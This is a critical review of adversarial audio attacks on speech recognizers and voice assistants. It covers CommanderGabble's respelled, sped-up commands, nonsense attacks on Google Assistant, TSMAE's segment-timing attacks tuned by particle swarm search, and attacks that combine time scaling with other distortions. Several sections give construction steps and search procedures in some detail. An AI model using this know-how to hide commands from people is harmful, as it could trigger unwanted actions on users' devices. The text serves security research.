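Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that most commercial recognizers transcribed commands accurately at up to 1.9× speed. Above that, accuracy fell and the services' transcripts began to differ from one another. Those services have since changed, and newer tests give quite different limits.

In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) found serious recognition problems at only 1.5× speed. PAREDA contains 3.9 hours of recordings of people discussing research papers on language technology. The researchers tested OpenAI's Whisper API, Microsoft's Phi-4, and CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe every word exactly as spoken. The table gives the WER by accent.

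| System | Australian, 1.0× → 1.5× | Indian, 1.0× → 1.5× | Northern Chinese, 1.0× → 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper API | 18.2% → 26.0% | 9.6% → 14.8% | 15.0% → 20.8% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% → 20.8% | 9.0% → 16.2% | 8.6% → 23.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% → 25.6% | 4.1% → 17.1% | 4.4% → 22.2% |

CrisperWhisper's errors roughly quadrupled or quintupled, while the Whisper API's rose by about half. Jin and colleagues call CrisperWhisper the most accurate of the three overall, but at 1.5× speed it wasn't the best on any of these accents.

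CrisperWhisper's starting error rates are probably too low, because the researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting its output by hand, and any mistake they missed was scored as correct. The transcripts also include fillers like "um", so some of the Whisper API's high starting error rate may come from leaving these out. The increases in error are therefore more informative than the starting levels, and by that measure the Whisper API was the most robust of the three. There was only one speaker per accent, so the differences between columns could come from the three speakers' individual habits as easily as from their accents. The researchers write that they "accelerate the speech to 1.5 times faster", but don't specify whether this also raised the pitch.

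An informal test of the Whisper API had much better results. In *How Audio Speed Affects Transcription Accuracy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from August 2024 or earlier, a user wanted to know whether speeding up audio would save on transcription fees. The user took spoken versions of two Wikipedia articles, an English one of about 18 minutes and a Dutch one of about 20, and ran each through Whisper three times at every speed from 1.1× to 4.0×. The table gives the range of the three results at some of those speeds.

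| Playback rate | English WER | Dutch WER |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 5.2–5.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.5× | 6.5–8.7% | 9.2% |
| 2.0× | 5.1–5.8% | 12.5–13.2% |
| 2.5× | 6.0–6.2% | 18.6% |
| 3.0× | 22.8–30.3% | 19.6% |
| 3.1× | 11.7–25.9% | 43.7–98.8% |
| 3.3× | 13.5–18.1% | 20.2% |
| 4.0× | 58.9–65.5% | 49.4–53.1% |

In English, recognition was hardly worse at 2.5× speed than at 1.1×. The word error rate (WER) rose at about 2.9×, and in each of the three runs it was two to four times as high at 3.0× as at 2.8×. In Dutch, recognition began to worsen at a lower speed.

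The user scored each transcript against Whisper's own transcript at normal speed, so the WER measures how much the output changed, not how much of it was wrong. There was one reader per language. According to the speed-up software's manual, quoted by someone in the thread, the software skips some samples above 2× instead of blending them. That could well be why the results are so erratic. The Dutch transcripts were close to gibberish in two of three runs at 3.1×, yet the WER was back to 20% at 3.3×. A real limit on the speed Whisper can handle wouldn't disappear at a higher speed. If the software was at fault, Whisper might cope with faster speech when the compression is cleaner.

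The same service lost accuracy at 1.5× in one test but not until 2.8× in another, probably in large part because the speakers differed. The people who read the Wikipedia articles weren't particularly fast to begin with, according to the forum user, while PAREDA's speakers were talking spontaneously. If the English reader spoke at 3 syllables per second and the PAREDA speakers at 5, the reader at 2.5× and the PAREDA speakers at 1.5× would both be at 7.5 syllables per second. Careful pronunciation must account for some of the remaining difference, as must the vocabulary, because an encyclopedia article has fewer unfinished sentences and less jargon than a conversation between researchers.

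Playback rate is thus as poor a guide for machines as it is for people. A synthesized voice pronounces everything clearly, so it is closer to the Wikipedia reader than to someone speaking spontaneously. The forum result, though informal, is therefore probably the better guide to attack recordings.

Milder speed-ups do less damage. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a benchmark for models that take in speech and answer questions about it, includes recordings played at 1.2× with the pitch raised to match. The models generally performed better on these than on noisy recordings, although Fun-Audio-Chat did 8.8% worse on dialects. In PAREDA, by contrast, 1.5× speed produced more errors than loud background noise in 13 of 15 comparisons. Whether speed or noise is worse depends on how much of each the researchers add.

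Recognition accuracy also depends on which parts of a recording are sped up most. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) describes AIxSpeed, a program that speeds up some moments of a recording more than others, to an average of about 1.3×. A recognizer based on wav2vec 2.0 made fewer errors on the result than on the same speech at a constant 1.3×. On one of the two sets of recordings, it also made fewer errors than on the unaltered originals. AIxSpeed had an advantage in this test because it used the same recognizer to choose the speeds. This matters little for attacks, because an attacker who can query the target service can tune a recording to it in the same way.

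These results don't establish a gap between Whisper and a human listener at 2.5×. Gransier and colleagues' young adult listeners repeated nearly every keyword at that speed when the original speech was slow and clear, and Whisper's output barely changed on similar material. A gap could still appear at higher speeds, or with a listener who isn't expecting speech. A short command would also give Whisper far less context for recovering a damaged word than an encyclopedia article does.

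## Respelled commands at high speed: construction and tests on transcription services

CommanderGabble changes a command's words as well as its speed, so it doesn't rely on speed alone to confuse listeners. The attacker replaces the target command with an attack phrase, a string of other words with similar sounds, and a speech synthesizer reads it at two to three times the normal rate. A listener should hear gibberish, but the recognizer's usual errors on fast speech (dropping, swapping and regrouping phonemes) should turn the phrase back into the command. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, the attack phrase for "open door" is "Old pan do our".

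The attacker needs a pronouncing dictionary, a commercial text-to-speech service, and a way to submit recordings to the target recognizer and read the results before launching the attack.

### From a command to an attack phrase

The program first looks up each word of the command in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which gives the phonemes of over 134,000 English words. It works with phonemes because the attack phrase has to sound like the command, and English spelling doesn't reliably show how a word is pronounced.

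The program then moves along each word, checking three phonemes at a time for a CVC sequence, and keeps any it finds. If a word has none, it takes each vowel with the consonant before it, or else with the consonant after it, or else alone. "Answer" [AE N S ER] therefore yields [AE N] and [S ER].

Zhang and colleagues chose CVC pieces because they expected recognizers to handle them well at high speed and because many English words have that shape, including 599 of the 5,000 most frequent.

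The program then has to turn each piece into a word, because the synthesizer reads text. The word's sounds must match the piece, and the piece must differ from the syllable it came from so that the phrase doesn't repeat the command. A match is far from guaranteed, because 24 consonants and 15 vowels allow 8,640 CVC combinations, and 599 common words can cover at most 7% of them. Rarer words and surnames cover more, and the published attack phrases include "Cass", "Dawe", "Orr" and "Murr". If no word fits, the program swaps the vowel for a similar one and searches again.

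"Broadcast" shows the whole procedure. The paper splits it into two pieces, and the conference slides by Zhang and colleagues complete the example.

| Step | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes of "broadcast" | B | R | AO | D | K | AE | S | T |
| Consonant or vowel | C | C | V | C | C | V | C | C |
| CVC pieces | (dropped) | R | AO | D | K | AE | S | (dropped) |
| After the vowel swap | | R | OW | D | K | AE | S | |
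| New words | | rode | rode | rode | Cass | Cass | Cass | |

The program drops the B and the T because they fall outside the two CVC pieces. [K AE S] already matches "Cass" and differs from the original syllable, which ended in T. [R AO D] needs a new vowel, and changing AO to OW gives "rode".

"Rode Cass" is quite close to "broadcast". Five of the eight phonemes are unchanged, one is different and two are missing, for a phoneme error rate (PER) of 3/8, or about 0.38. Someone who heard "rode Cass" clearly, in a setting where "broadcast" was a likely command, might well guess the command. The respelling makes it harder to recognize, but a phrase like this one also has to be sped up to hide the command.

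### Choosing a similar vowel

Zhang and colleagues change vowels because earlier listening research found that vowels contribute more than consonants to people's understanding of speech. The new vowel should be different enough to mislead a person but close enough that the recognizer still outputs the original word.

To measure closeness, they give each vowel V a set F of articulatory features: how high the tongue is, how far back it is, whether the lips are rounded, and whether the vowel is tense or lax (how much muscular effort it takes). They then compare two vowels with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features the vowels share by the number of different features they have between them:

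J(V₁, V₂) = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂| = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂| − |F₁ ∩ F₂|)

AO and OW are both back vowels with rounded lips, but the tongue is higher for OW. If both count as tense, they share three of their four features, so J = 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. Identical vowels give 4/4 = 1, and vowels with no shared features give 0/8 = 0.

Zhang and colleagues write that a Jaccard index of 0 means two vowels have exactly the same features and 1 means they share none, which is the reverse of what the formula gives. The program tries replacement vowels "from smallest to largest Jaccard index", so if it followed the formula, it would start with the least similar vowel. Starting with the most similar vowel, as their description implies, fits both their stated aim and the change from AO to OW in "broadcast". They most likely used the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, and printed the formula for the index.

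The measure is also coarse, because with four features per vowel, J can only be 0, 1/7, 1/3, 3/5 or 1. Several vowels will often tie for most similar, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between them.

A bigger doubt is whether replacing a vowel with a similar one misleads people more than it misleads recognizers. The substitutions a recognizer is most likely to accept are presumably also the ones people most easily overlook, as they do when listening to someone with a different accent. Even if vowels matter more than consonants to listeners overall, a small change to a vowel may not confuse them.

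### Speed, checks and second attempts

Google's text-to-speech service reads the attack phrase at playback rates from 2.0× to 3.0×. Zhang and colleagues expected people to understand recordings slower than this and recognizers to fail on faster ones. The lower limit is optimistic, since young listeners can understand slow, clear speech almost perfectly even when it is played at 2.5×. Near 2.0×, hiding the command from listeners probably depends mostly on the respelling.

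Each recording then goes to the target recognizer. If this is a transcription service, its output must match the target command exactly. Recordings that pass go to human listeners, whose answers must differ enough from the command in both words and phonemes.

If a recording fails with the recognizer, the program changes how it splits the words. Zhang and colleagues noticed that recognizers often dropped the first sound of a word. For example, "open" [OW P AH N] has one CVC piece, [P AH N], and recognizers often returned "pen". For words with this pattern, the revised rule keeps the first two phonemes as a separate piece. For words that begin with a consonant cluster, it keeps the first consonant and removes the others before the vowel, so "broadcast" would keep its B and lose its R.

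If people understand the recording, the program doubles each single vowel and splits the word between the two copies. This seems to be how "back" became "bad ack" and "door" became "dawe orr" in the published phrase for "Show me the back door camera". The longer phrase should sound less like the original command, although the repeated vowels could help an attentive listener.

The human check is slow because somebody has to listen. Zhang and colleagues suggest paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge many recordings at once. They tested the attack only in American English but think it could be adapted to languages such as Spanish and German.

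### Nonsense commands without the speed

Three years earlier, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, had respelled commands without speeding them up. They first tested how Google Assistant handles meaningless sounds. One of them said "voo terg spron" three times, and the assistant returned "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". It matched the sounds to real words each time, whereas a person would probably have recognized them as nonsense.

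They then replaced the opening consonants of each word in a command so that the new word rhymed with the old one. "Turn light blue" became "hurn glight squoo", and "What's my name" became "smots kai spaim". Their program discarded any result that was a real English word, while Zhang and colleagues' program accepted only real words. Bispham and colleagues could use nonsense words because they gave the synthesizer phonetic symbols instead of ordinary spelling.

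The researchers generated random variations in batches of 100 and submitted them as files until they had three working phrases for each of five commands. These 15 successes took around 2,000 tests, or roughly 133 each. A sixth command, "Who am I", never worked. Success did not require an exact transcript. The assistant turned the light off after transcribing one phrase as "turns off the light", so the attack depended partly on how the assistant interpreted text.

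Files that worked once also worked when reused, but recordings played through a loudspeaker were much less reliable. Bispham and colleagues combined 15 working versions of "Hey Google" with the 15 working commands and played all 225 combinations from a phone to a microphone. Four triggered the right action, but not every time they were played.

The listening test included 12 working phrases, and 17 people gave usable answers. Three of them identified one phrase as "turn on light", and nobody identified any of the others. Eight found no meaning in any of the phrases. Bispham and colleagues later write that none of the listeners heard a voice command, which contradicts their own results. Still, most of the phrases were well hidden from this small group.

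This seems to weaken the reasoning behind CommanderGabble's vowel swaps. If people rely mainly on vowels, phrases that keep every vowel of the command should be easy to understand, but these mostly weren't. Word beginnings may matter just as much as vowels, or a listener who isn't expecting a command may be easy to mislead whichever is changed.

The results also show that a recognizer can transcribe nonsense as a command at normal speed. Bispham and colleagues suggest that the language model contributes to this, because once the recognizer has transcribed one nonsense word as "turn", it's more likely to transcribe the next as "light". The same could happen with CommanderGabble, since people are far more likely to say "broadcast" to a voice assistant than "rode Cass".

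### Results on four transcription services

Zhang and colleagues tested CommanderGabble on Amazon Transcribe, Google Speech-to-Text, IBM Watson Speech to Text and Microsoft Azure's speech service. They drew 100 commands at random from lists of common Alexa and Google Assistant commands. In their workshop slides, they break the commands down by length and list 11 playback rates, from 2.0× to 3.0× in steps of 0.1. That makes 1,100 recordings before any revisions.

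For comparison, they synthesized each command in its ordinary words at the same playback rate as its attack recording. They call these recordings "normal", although the speech is just as fast.

| Commands | Number | Example | Average accuracy of attack recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (one word) | 27 | "Louder" | 85% |
| Medium (two or three words) | 26 | "Turn up volume" | 95% |
| Long (more than three words) | 47 | "Where is my stuff?" | 87% |
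| All | 100 | | 90% |

The plain commands averaged only 28%. Accuracy here means that the service returned the target command with no mistakes.

The overall figure doesn't quite match the figures for the three groups, which average 88.5% when weighted by size. Rounding explains at most part of the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues also claim that the attack can disguise "as many as 96 out of 100" commands. They don't explain how this figure relates to the 90% or why the other four commands failed. The 96 could be the result on the best of the four services, or the number of commands that worked on at least one.

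The term "disguise" also goes beyond what these tests measured. The file results show what the services transcribed, and volunteers in the later listening test heard attack recordings for only 18 commands and three wake-up words. Most of the 100 commands have no published results from listeners.

In a smaller comparison, Zhang and colleagues picked nine commands at random, three of each length, and made an attack recording and a plain fast recording of each. All four services transcribed all nine attack recordings correctly, but they were much less accurate on the plain recordings.

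| Service | Short, plain | Medium, plain | Long, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| IBM Watson | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Long commands did worst partly because a single wrong word made the whole transcription count as a failure. If a service had a 75% chance of getting each word right, and errors were independent, it would transcribe a four-word command perfectly only about 32% of the time. So the services could have recognized most of the words and still had an accuracy of 28%.

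The same rule may explain why medium-length attack phrases did best. A single word gives the language model no context, and a long command has more words that can be transcribed wrongly. The differences are fairly small, though, and each of the shorter groups had only 26 or 27 commands.

### The attack recordings had already passed a test

The 90% result for respelled commands and the 28% result for plain ones don't give the chance that each kind of command will work, because the two sets of recordings were treated differently. CommanderGabble tries different speeds, checks the service's output, and revises the phrase if it fails, so the final recordings are ones the service has already transcribed correctly. Each plain command was played at the speed that had worked for its attack phrase, with no search for a speed that suited it.

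Searching over several speeds could raise a plain command's chance of success. If that chance were 28% at any one speed and attempts at 11 speeds were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.72¹¹, or about 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a command that fails at 2.4× will often fail at 2.5× too, so the true figure would be lower. Even three independent attempts would raise the chance to 63%. Some of the gap between 28% and 90% must therefore come from the search, but the published results don't show how much.

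Zhang and colleagues define accuracy as successful transcriptions divided by "transcription attempts". Their 90% is probably the share of commands for which the search found a working recording, averaged over the four services. It seems very unlikely that they counted every speed and every failed phrase as an attempt, because one of their published phrases worked only between 2.0× and 2.1×, and the execution check is meant to remove failures.

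That's a reasonable thing to measure from an attacker's point of view. Someone who sends audio files to a service can select recordings as part of the attack and needs only one that works. Bispham and colleagues' experience suggests that a working file usually keeps working, at least until the service changes. But we can infer little from the result about how often a newly respelled command would work on the first attempt, or how well the respelling rules work on their own.

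Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many recordings they submitted for each success. If it took five, the attack requires little effort and the rules predict well what a recognizer will transcribe. If it took 500, the rules are little better than guesswork, and a service might notice a customer submitting hundreds of versions of the same gibberish. Bispham and colleagues' figure of one in 133 is much lower than 90%, but it's more informative because it includes the failures.

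Some later papers report both an attack's success rate and the number of queries it needed. *ALIF* (2024) describes an attack that alters the features from which a speech synthesizer generates its audio. Its average success rate was at least 95.8% on four commercial services, using 35 queries per attack. CommanderGabble may have needed more or fewer queries.

Playing the same recording several times would show whether a success was a fluke of one playing, but not how many other recordings failed along the way. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), for example, reports results averaged over ten loudspeaker playings of each attack recording. To learn how many recordings failed, someone would have to settle the rules and the number of attempts in advance, apply them to new commands, and count every failure.

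The attack recordings also seem to have been specific to each service. In the paper's defence tests, a second service nearly always transcribed an attack recording differently from the first, which would be impossible if the same recordings had succeeded about 90% of the time on all four services. So "universal" in the paper's title must mean that the method worked on every service, not that any one recording did.

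### Does the attack need high speed?

Zhang and colleagues believe that high speed distorts the attack phrase in a way that brings back the command. Testing this would require playing the same phrases at normal speed, which they do not report doing.

If a service transcribed "rode Cass" as "broadcast" at 1.0×, the high speed would serve only to confuse people, and the attack would be a variation on Bispham and colleagues' nonsense phrases. If the service instead returned "rode Cass" at 1.0× and "broadcast" at 2.5×, that would be good evidence for Zhang and colleagues' account of what speed distortion does.

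An attack that relies on distortion should get weaker as recognizers get better at fast speech, because an accurate recognizer would transcribe the attack phrase as spoken. Whisper, which coped well with clear English speech at 2.5× in the informal forum test, might return "rode Cass". It could also return "broadcast", because its decoder favours likely text, although commands are less likely in general transcription than in speech to a voice assistant. In PAREDA, by contrast, recognizers made many more errors at only 1.5×, so there may still be enough distortion to exploit with some voices. Nobody seems to have tested CommanderGabble's phrases on Whisper, so these are guesses.

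It is also odd that, in the main result, the attack recordings did about three times as well as the plain ones. A plain recording of "broadcast" has all the right sounds in the right order, while "Rode Cass" lacks two of them and has the wrong vowel in the middle. If both are equally fast, the plain recording should be easier to transcribe as "broadcast".

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to their construction rules, which build each phrase from pieces that survive high speed and anticipate the recognizer's errors. They may be right, but the search would produce the same pattern even if the rules did little. Some attack phrases may also last longer than the plain commands. "Dawe orr" has two syllables where "door" has one, so at the same playback rate it probably gives the recognizer more frames for the same sounds. A synthesizer may also pronounce separate words more fully than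 syllables inside a word. The comparison matched playback rate but not duration, so the plain commands may have been spoken faster than the attack phrases.

Comparing recordings of equal duration would test this. Giving the plain commands the same number of attempts would show how much of the advantage came from the search. Neither test would take much work, because Zhang and colleagues had already automated the file submissions.

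### Replication

No independent replication of CommanderGabble appears to have been published. Zhang and colleagues released the attack recordings, the procedures for their key experiments and the listening questionnaire. Reviewers rated this package "functional", which means the materials were documented and usable, not that anyone had repeated the study with new commands and got similar results.

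Rebuilding the attack from the paper alone would require some guesses. The vowel ranking contradicts its formula, and the printed pseudocode resets a counter wrongly, so a literal implementation could find [K AE S] in "broadcast" repeatedly. The opening example also departs from the published rules, which would not add the L and D of "old" to "open". These look like errors in the write-up rather than in the experiment, but they would make it hard to tell whether a failed replication was due to the attack or the reconstruction.

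More work has been published on nonsense attacks, but by largely the same researchers. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2019) added a second kind of attack, which uses ordinary sentences that Alexa accepts as commands even though they mean something else. Bispham, Janse van Rensburg and colleagues presented both kinds again in *Black-Box Attacks via the Speech Interface Using Linguistically Crafted Input*.

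Submitting the original recordings to the same companies' current services would show whether the files still work. A failure would be weak evidence against the method, since an attacker would run a new search against the new software. Until someone runs this test, the 90% figure is a result for four commercial services as they were in 2021.

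## Attacks that change only the timing of a recording

CommanderGabble changes both a command's words and its speed, so it's hard to tell from its results how much the speed change contributes on its own. In TSMAE, the attacker speeds up some segments of an ordinary speech recording and slows down others, without changing the words or adding noise. In one published example, DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer from Mozilla, transcribes an altered recording of "An old pen of the doctor" as "Open the door".

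This makes TSMAE a cleaner test of timing. The voice and the words stay the same, so if a recognizer gets the original right and the altered version wrong, the cause must be either the new timing or damage from the software that changed it. Such damage is plausible when the segments are short. A voice that vibrates 100 times a second completes only two vibrations in 20 milliseconds, so software that doubles the speed of a 20-millisecond segment must remove one and join what is left. A rough join can add a faint click. If the same error appeared with several time-scale methods, timing would be the more likely cause.

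### Searching for the right speeds

TSMAE treats the recognizer as a black box that returns only text, so it has no access to the gradients that would otherwise guide changes to the speed of each segment. It instead uses particle swarm optimization, a search method that needs only a score for each attempt.

The method imitates a flock of birds, as *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) explains. Each "particle" is a candidate solution, which for TSMAE means a list of speeds, one for each segment that the attacker alters. The attacker makes a recording from every list, submits the recordings, and scores the text that comes back. Each candidate then moves in a direction that combines its previous movement, the best speeds it has tried so far, and the best speeds that any candidate has tried. For segment j of candidate i, the standard update is

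v_ij ← w·v_ij + c₁r₁(p_ij − x_ij) + c₂r₂(g_j − x_ij)

x_ij ← x_ij + v_ij

where x_ij is the segment's current speed, v_ij is how far the speed moves in this round, p_ij is the speed in the candidate's own best attempt, and g_j is the speed in the best attempt overall. The inertia weight w sets how much of the previous movement carries over, and c₁ and c₂ set the pull of the two best attempts. The random numbers r₁ and r₂, between 0 and 1, stop the candidates from all taking the same path.

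Suppose a candidate has a segment speed of 1.4× after an increase of 0.1 in the last round. Its own best result came at 1.2× and the swarm's best at 1.8×. With w = 0.5, c₁ = c₂ = 1.4961, r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.6, the next change is 0.05 − 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.32, which brings the speed to 1.72×.

The value 1.4961 comes from *SirenAttack* (2019), an earlier attack on DeepSpeech and other recognizers that used a swarm of 25 particles to search for noise. It started w at 0.9 so that the candidates ranged widely, then lowered it to 0.1 so that they settled around the best solution. *ALIF* also uses a swarm, to find changes to a speech synthesizer's internal features that still work when the audio is played through a loudspeaker. All three attacks use the same update rule, but the numbers represent something different in TSMAE.

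The attacker also has to decide how to score the transcripts. For a targeted attack, one simple score is the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the target command. "An old pen of the doctor" is five edits from "Open the door" (three deletions and two substitutions). A candidate that produced "An open of the door" would be only two edits away, and the other candidates would move towards its speeds.

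This score gives the swarm little guidance because most small changes in speed leave the text unchanged, so many candidates tie. Counting phonemes or letters instead of words would help somewhat, but swarms can be slow even with better feedback. *Who is Real Bob?* attacks speaker-identification software that returns a numerical score. A swarm needed more attempts and more time than the paper's own method in every comparison but one, and in that one it succeeded on only a single voice.

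### Causing an error with one segment

TSMAE's untargeted attack changes the speed of a single segment, which can be as short as 20 milliseconds. It has a reported 100% success rate on DeepSpeech within 50 queries. In the examples given, "Restart phone now" becomes "Return", and "Can I help you" becomes "Cannot help you". The second change turns an offer into a refusal with a WER of only 0.5.

A listener would notice if the attacker sped up the whole recording. But doubling the speed of one 20-millisecond segment shortens it by only 10 milliseconds, which most people presumably wouldn't notice.

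It is unclear why such a small change matters. It could damage a brief sound needed for recognition, such as the burst of a "t". It also moves everything after the segment 10 milliseconds earlier, so the recognizer's later frames may start at slightly different points in the speech. If this shift alone is enough to change the transcript, the speed of the segment hardly matters, and DeepSpeech is simply unstable. Trimming 10 milliseconds of silence from the start of each recording would shift the frames without altering any speech, and so show how often the shift alone changes the transcript.

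Other recognizers tolerate far more disruption, as wav2vec 2.0 did when Deng and colleagues scrambled the inside of every phoneme. The TSMAE test used a different recognizer, but the two results would be compatible even if it hadn't. Deng and colleagues measured the effect of arbitrary damage, while a TSMAE attacker can try many harmless changes and keep the one that causes an error.

The 100% success rate is less impressive than it sounds because the attack is allowed up to 50 queries. If a random change to a random segment had a 10% chance of causing an error, and attempts were independent, 50 attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. A swarm of 25 would complete only two rounds in 50 queries, which is hardly enough for information to pass between candidates. Random guessing might do nearly as well, and comparing the attack with it would show whether the optimization contributes much.

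This attack has a narrower use than a hidden command. It needs a recording, because the attacker can't change the timing of someone speaking live to a phone. It could spoil automatic captions or the transcript of a voicemail, and the reader might not suspect a mistake in a case like "Cannot help you".

### Turning a harmless sentence into a command

The targeted attack must produce one chosen output by altering speeds, which is much harder than causing just any error. The table lines up the phonemes in the developers' main example.

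| Spoken word | an | old | pen | of | the | doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken phonemes | AE N | OW L D | P EH N | AH V | DH AH | D AA K T ER |
| Phonemes in the output | (none) | OW | P AH N | (none) | DH AH | D AO R |
| Word in the output | (none) | open | open | (none) | the | door |

The sentence has 17 phonemes and the command has nine, six of which are already in the sentence in the right order. To output the command, the recognizer has to change three other phonemes into similar sounds and drop the remaining eight, but it doesn't have to add any. Recognizers usually drop or alter phonemes when they make errors on fast speech, so an attacker would presumably speed up "an", "of" and the middle of "doctor" and leave the sounds the command needs closer to normal speed.

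CommanderGabble's attack phrase for "open door" was "Old pan do our", which begins with almost the same two words. Two research groups thus found that nearly the same words could make a recognizer output "open". One group assembled words and sped them all up, while the other altered the timing within a sentence.

The other published examples also depend heavily on lost sounds.

| What the speaker says | What DeepSpeech outputs | Words |
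|---|---|---|
| "An old pen of the doctor" | "Open the door" | 6 → 3 |
| "These durn red lights" | "Turn right" | 4 → 2 |
| "Next order" | "No" | 2 → 1 |
| "You eat salad" | "Yes" | 3 → 1 |

In every case the output has at most half as many words as the sentence. These examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the attacker needs a sentence that already contains most of the command, with extra sounds in between that the recognizer can miss.

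"Yes" and "No" are much easier targets than "Open the door", because only two or three phonemes have to survive the change in timing. Such short words could still do harm if a voice assistant had just asked the user to confirm a purchase.

Unlike CommanderGabble's gibberish, a TSMAE recording can be intelligible to people and still hide the command. Even someone who is good at following fast speech won't hear the command, because the words they make out are "An old pen of the doctor". The attacker only needs a speed at which the recognizer makes a particular mistake that people don't, rather than one at which the recognizer succeeds and people fail.

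An ordinary sentence is also less likely to arouse suspicion than gibberish, especially in a video or radio programme, where people expect speech. But the published sentences aren't entirely ordinary. "An old pen of the doctor" is grammatical but unnatural, and "durn" is an old-fashioned regional form of "darn". Uneven timing could make them sound even stranger. A listener might well remember such a phrase, particularly if the door opened right after it.

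The main practical limit is probably finding a suitable sentence. CommanderGabble's program can build an attack phrase for almost any command because the phrase doesn't have to make sense. TSMAE needs a phrase that both makes sense and sounds like the command. "Open the door" has at least one such phrase, but a command containing an unusual name may have none. The attacker could use a language model or search a large collection of sentences for the right phonemes in the right order, but would still have to test each candidate on the target recognizer.

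### How well it works on different recognizers

The developers tested TSMAE on two open-source recognizers, DeepSpeech and Sphinx, and four commercial ones, from IBM, Google, Baidu and iFLYTEK. They say the results show that the attack is feasible on all six. This is a much weaker claim than the 100% success rate for untargeted attacks on DeepSpeech, because one working recording per system would be enough to support it. It doesn't establish how many commands would work on Google's service or how many queries each would take.

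The published sentence pairs come from version 0.7.1 of DeepSpeech, which Mozilla released in 2020. Mozilla has since stopped developing the software. Sphinx is even older, and its statistical model of speech has little in common with a current neural recognizer. The results on commercial recognizers are more relevant to practical risk, but the companies have presumably changed those recognizers since the tests.

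According to the developers, the targeted attack is robust to changes in the model version and the source of the speech. If so, an attacker could prepare a recording on one version and use it on the next. This would be quite surprising for an attack that relied on tiny details of timing. It is easier to believe for a pair like "An old pen of the doctor" and "Open the door", where the sounds are already close and the timing only has to tip the balance. (The developers also played a recording to an Amazon Echo and tested the attack against existing defences.)

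As with CommanderGabble, recognizers that handle fast speech better could make the targeted attack harder, but a bias toward likely text could make it easier, since "Open the door" is a far more common phrase than "An old pen of the doctor". Running the published recordings through Whisper would be a first step, but a fair test would need a new search for speeds that work on Whisper.

### Speed combined with other distortions

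Researchers had sped up hidden voice commands before CommanderGabble and TSMAE, but as one distortion among several. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) distorted a clear recording of a command, such as "Pay money", in up to four ways, aiming for audio that people would hear as noise but a recognizer would still transcribe correctly.

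| Distortion | What it does to the recording | Why a recognizer should cope |
|---|---|---|
| Time-domain inversion | Flips the signal within very short windows | The strength of each frequency stays about the same |
| Random phase generation | Gives each frequency a random phase | Many recognizers ignore phase |
| High-frequency addition | Adds loud tones above the range of speech | A filter removes them |
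| Time scaling | Speeds up the recording | Recognizers have to handle people who talk fast |

The first three distortions alter information that a recognizer usually discards, so in principle they should have little effect on its transcription. Time scaling, by contrast, leaves the recognizer with fewer frames for each phoneme. The researchers submitted the same command at a range of speeds to find the highest speed each recognizer could handle.

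The paper describes time scaling as discarding samples while keeping the sample rate the same. Taken literally, that would raise the pitch, but the paper says the frequencies don't change, so the software probably removed short stretches of sound instead. The reported speeds are also ambiguous. The paper defines the setting as the percentage increase in tempo, so 300% would mean 4.0×, but it also calls the setting a "factor", which would make it 3.0×.

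The full attack worked on all ten recognizers the researchers tested, including services from Google, IBM and Microsoft. They report a 100% success rate, meaning they found at least one working recording for every phrase they tried on each system. For the commercial services, this took fewer than ten queries. On recognizers they ran themselves, they also distorted each word separately and then tried the combinations, because a recognizer may tolerate more distortion of "pay" than of "money". TSMAE takes a similar idea further by using different speeds for different segments.

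Speed accounts for very little of this success. Abdullah and colleagues list the settings behind their most distorted recordings for seven recognizers, and only the recordings for Kaldi-DNN, an open-source system, used time scaling. The recordings for the other six used time-domain inversion alone. Of the four sample recordings they put online, one combines inversion with time scaling and none uses time scaling by itself. They acknowledge that speed alone may not stop people from understanding a command.

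The recognizers apparently tolerated only a limited amount of total distortion, so speeding up a recording left less room for inversion. Recordings with the shortest inversion windows, about one millisecond, sounded the most distorted, and speeding them up as well made recognition less likely. Recordings with longer windows could be sped up the most. In early experiments, the best results came from very short windows, added high tones, and a time-scaling factor of 150%. That means either 1.5 or 2.5 times the original speed, and young listeners can follow slow, clear speech at both.

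Abdullah and colleagues didn't run a formal listening test, so it is unknown how much speeding up the recordings helped disguise them. They argue that a small study would be little better than anecdote, and rely instead on established research into hearing and their own judgement of which recordings sounded worst. That isn't a convincing reason to skip the test, because a recording can sound terrible and still be intelligible. If flipping a window means playing it backwards, the disguise is also doubtful because people can understand speech even when longer stretches than these are reversed. On their samples page, they warn that the recordings become understandable as soon as someone knows the text, so they don't reveal it. A person who expected a command might therefore recognize one.

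To measure what speed contributes, researchers could play the same command to two groups of people, one hearing it with inversion alone and the other with inversion and time scaling. Without such a comparison, the paper supports only the conclusion that some recognizers can still transcribe a command after an attacker has both distorted it and sped it up. Attacks that adjust both speaking rate and pitch have the same problem, because a success rate for the combination doesn't isolate the effect of speaking rate.

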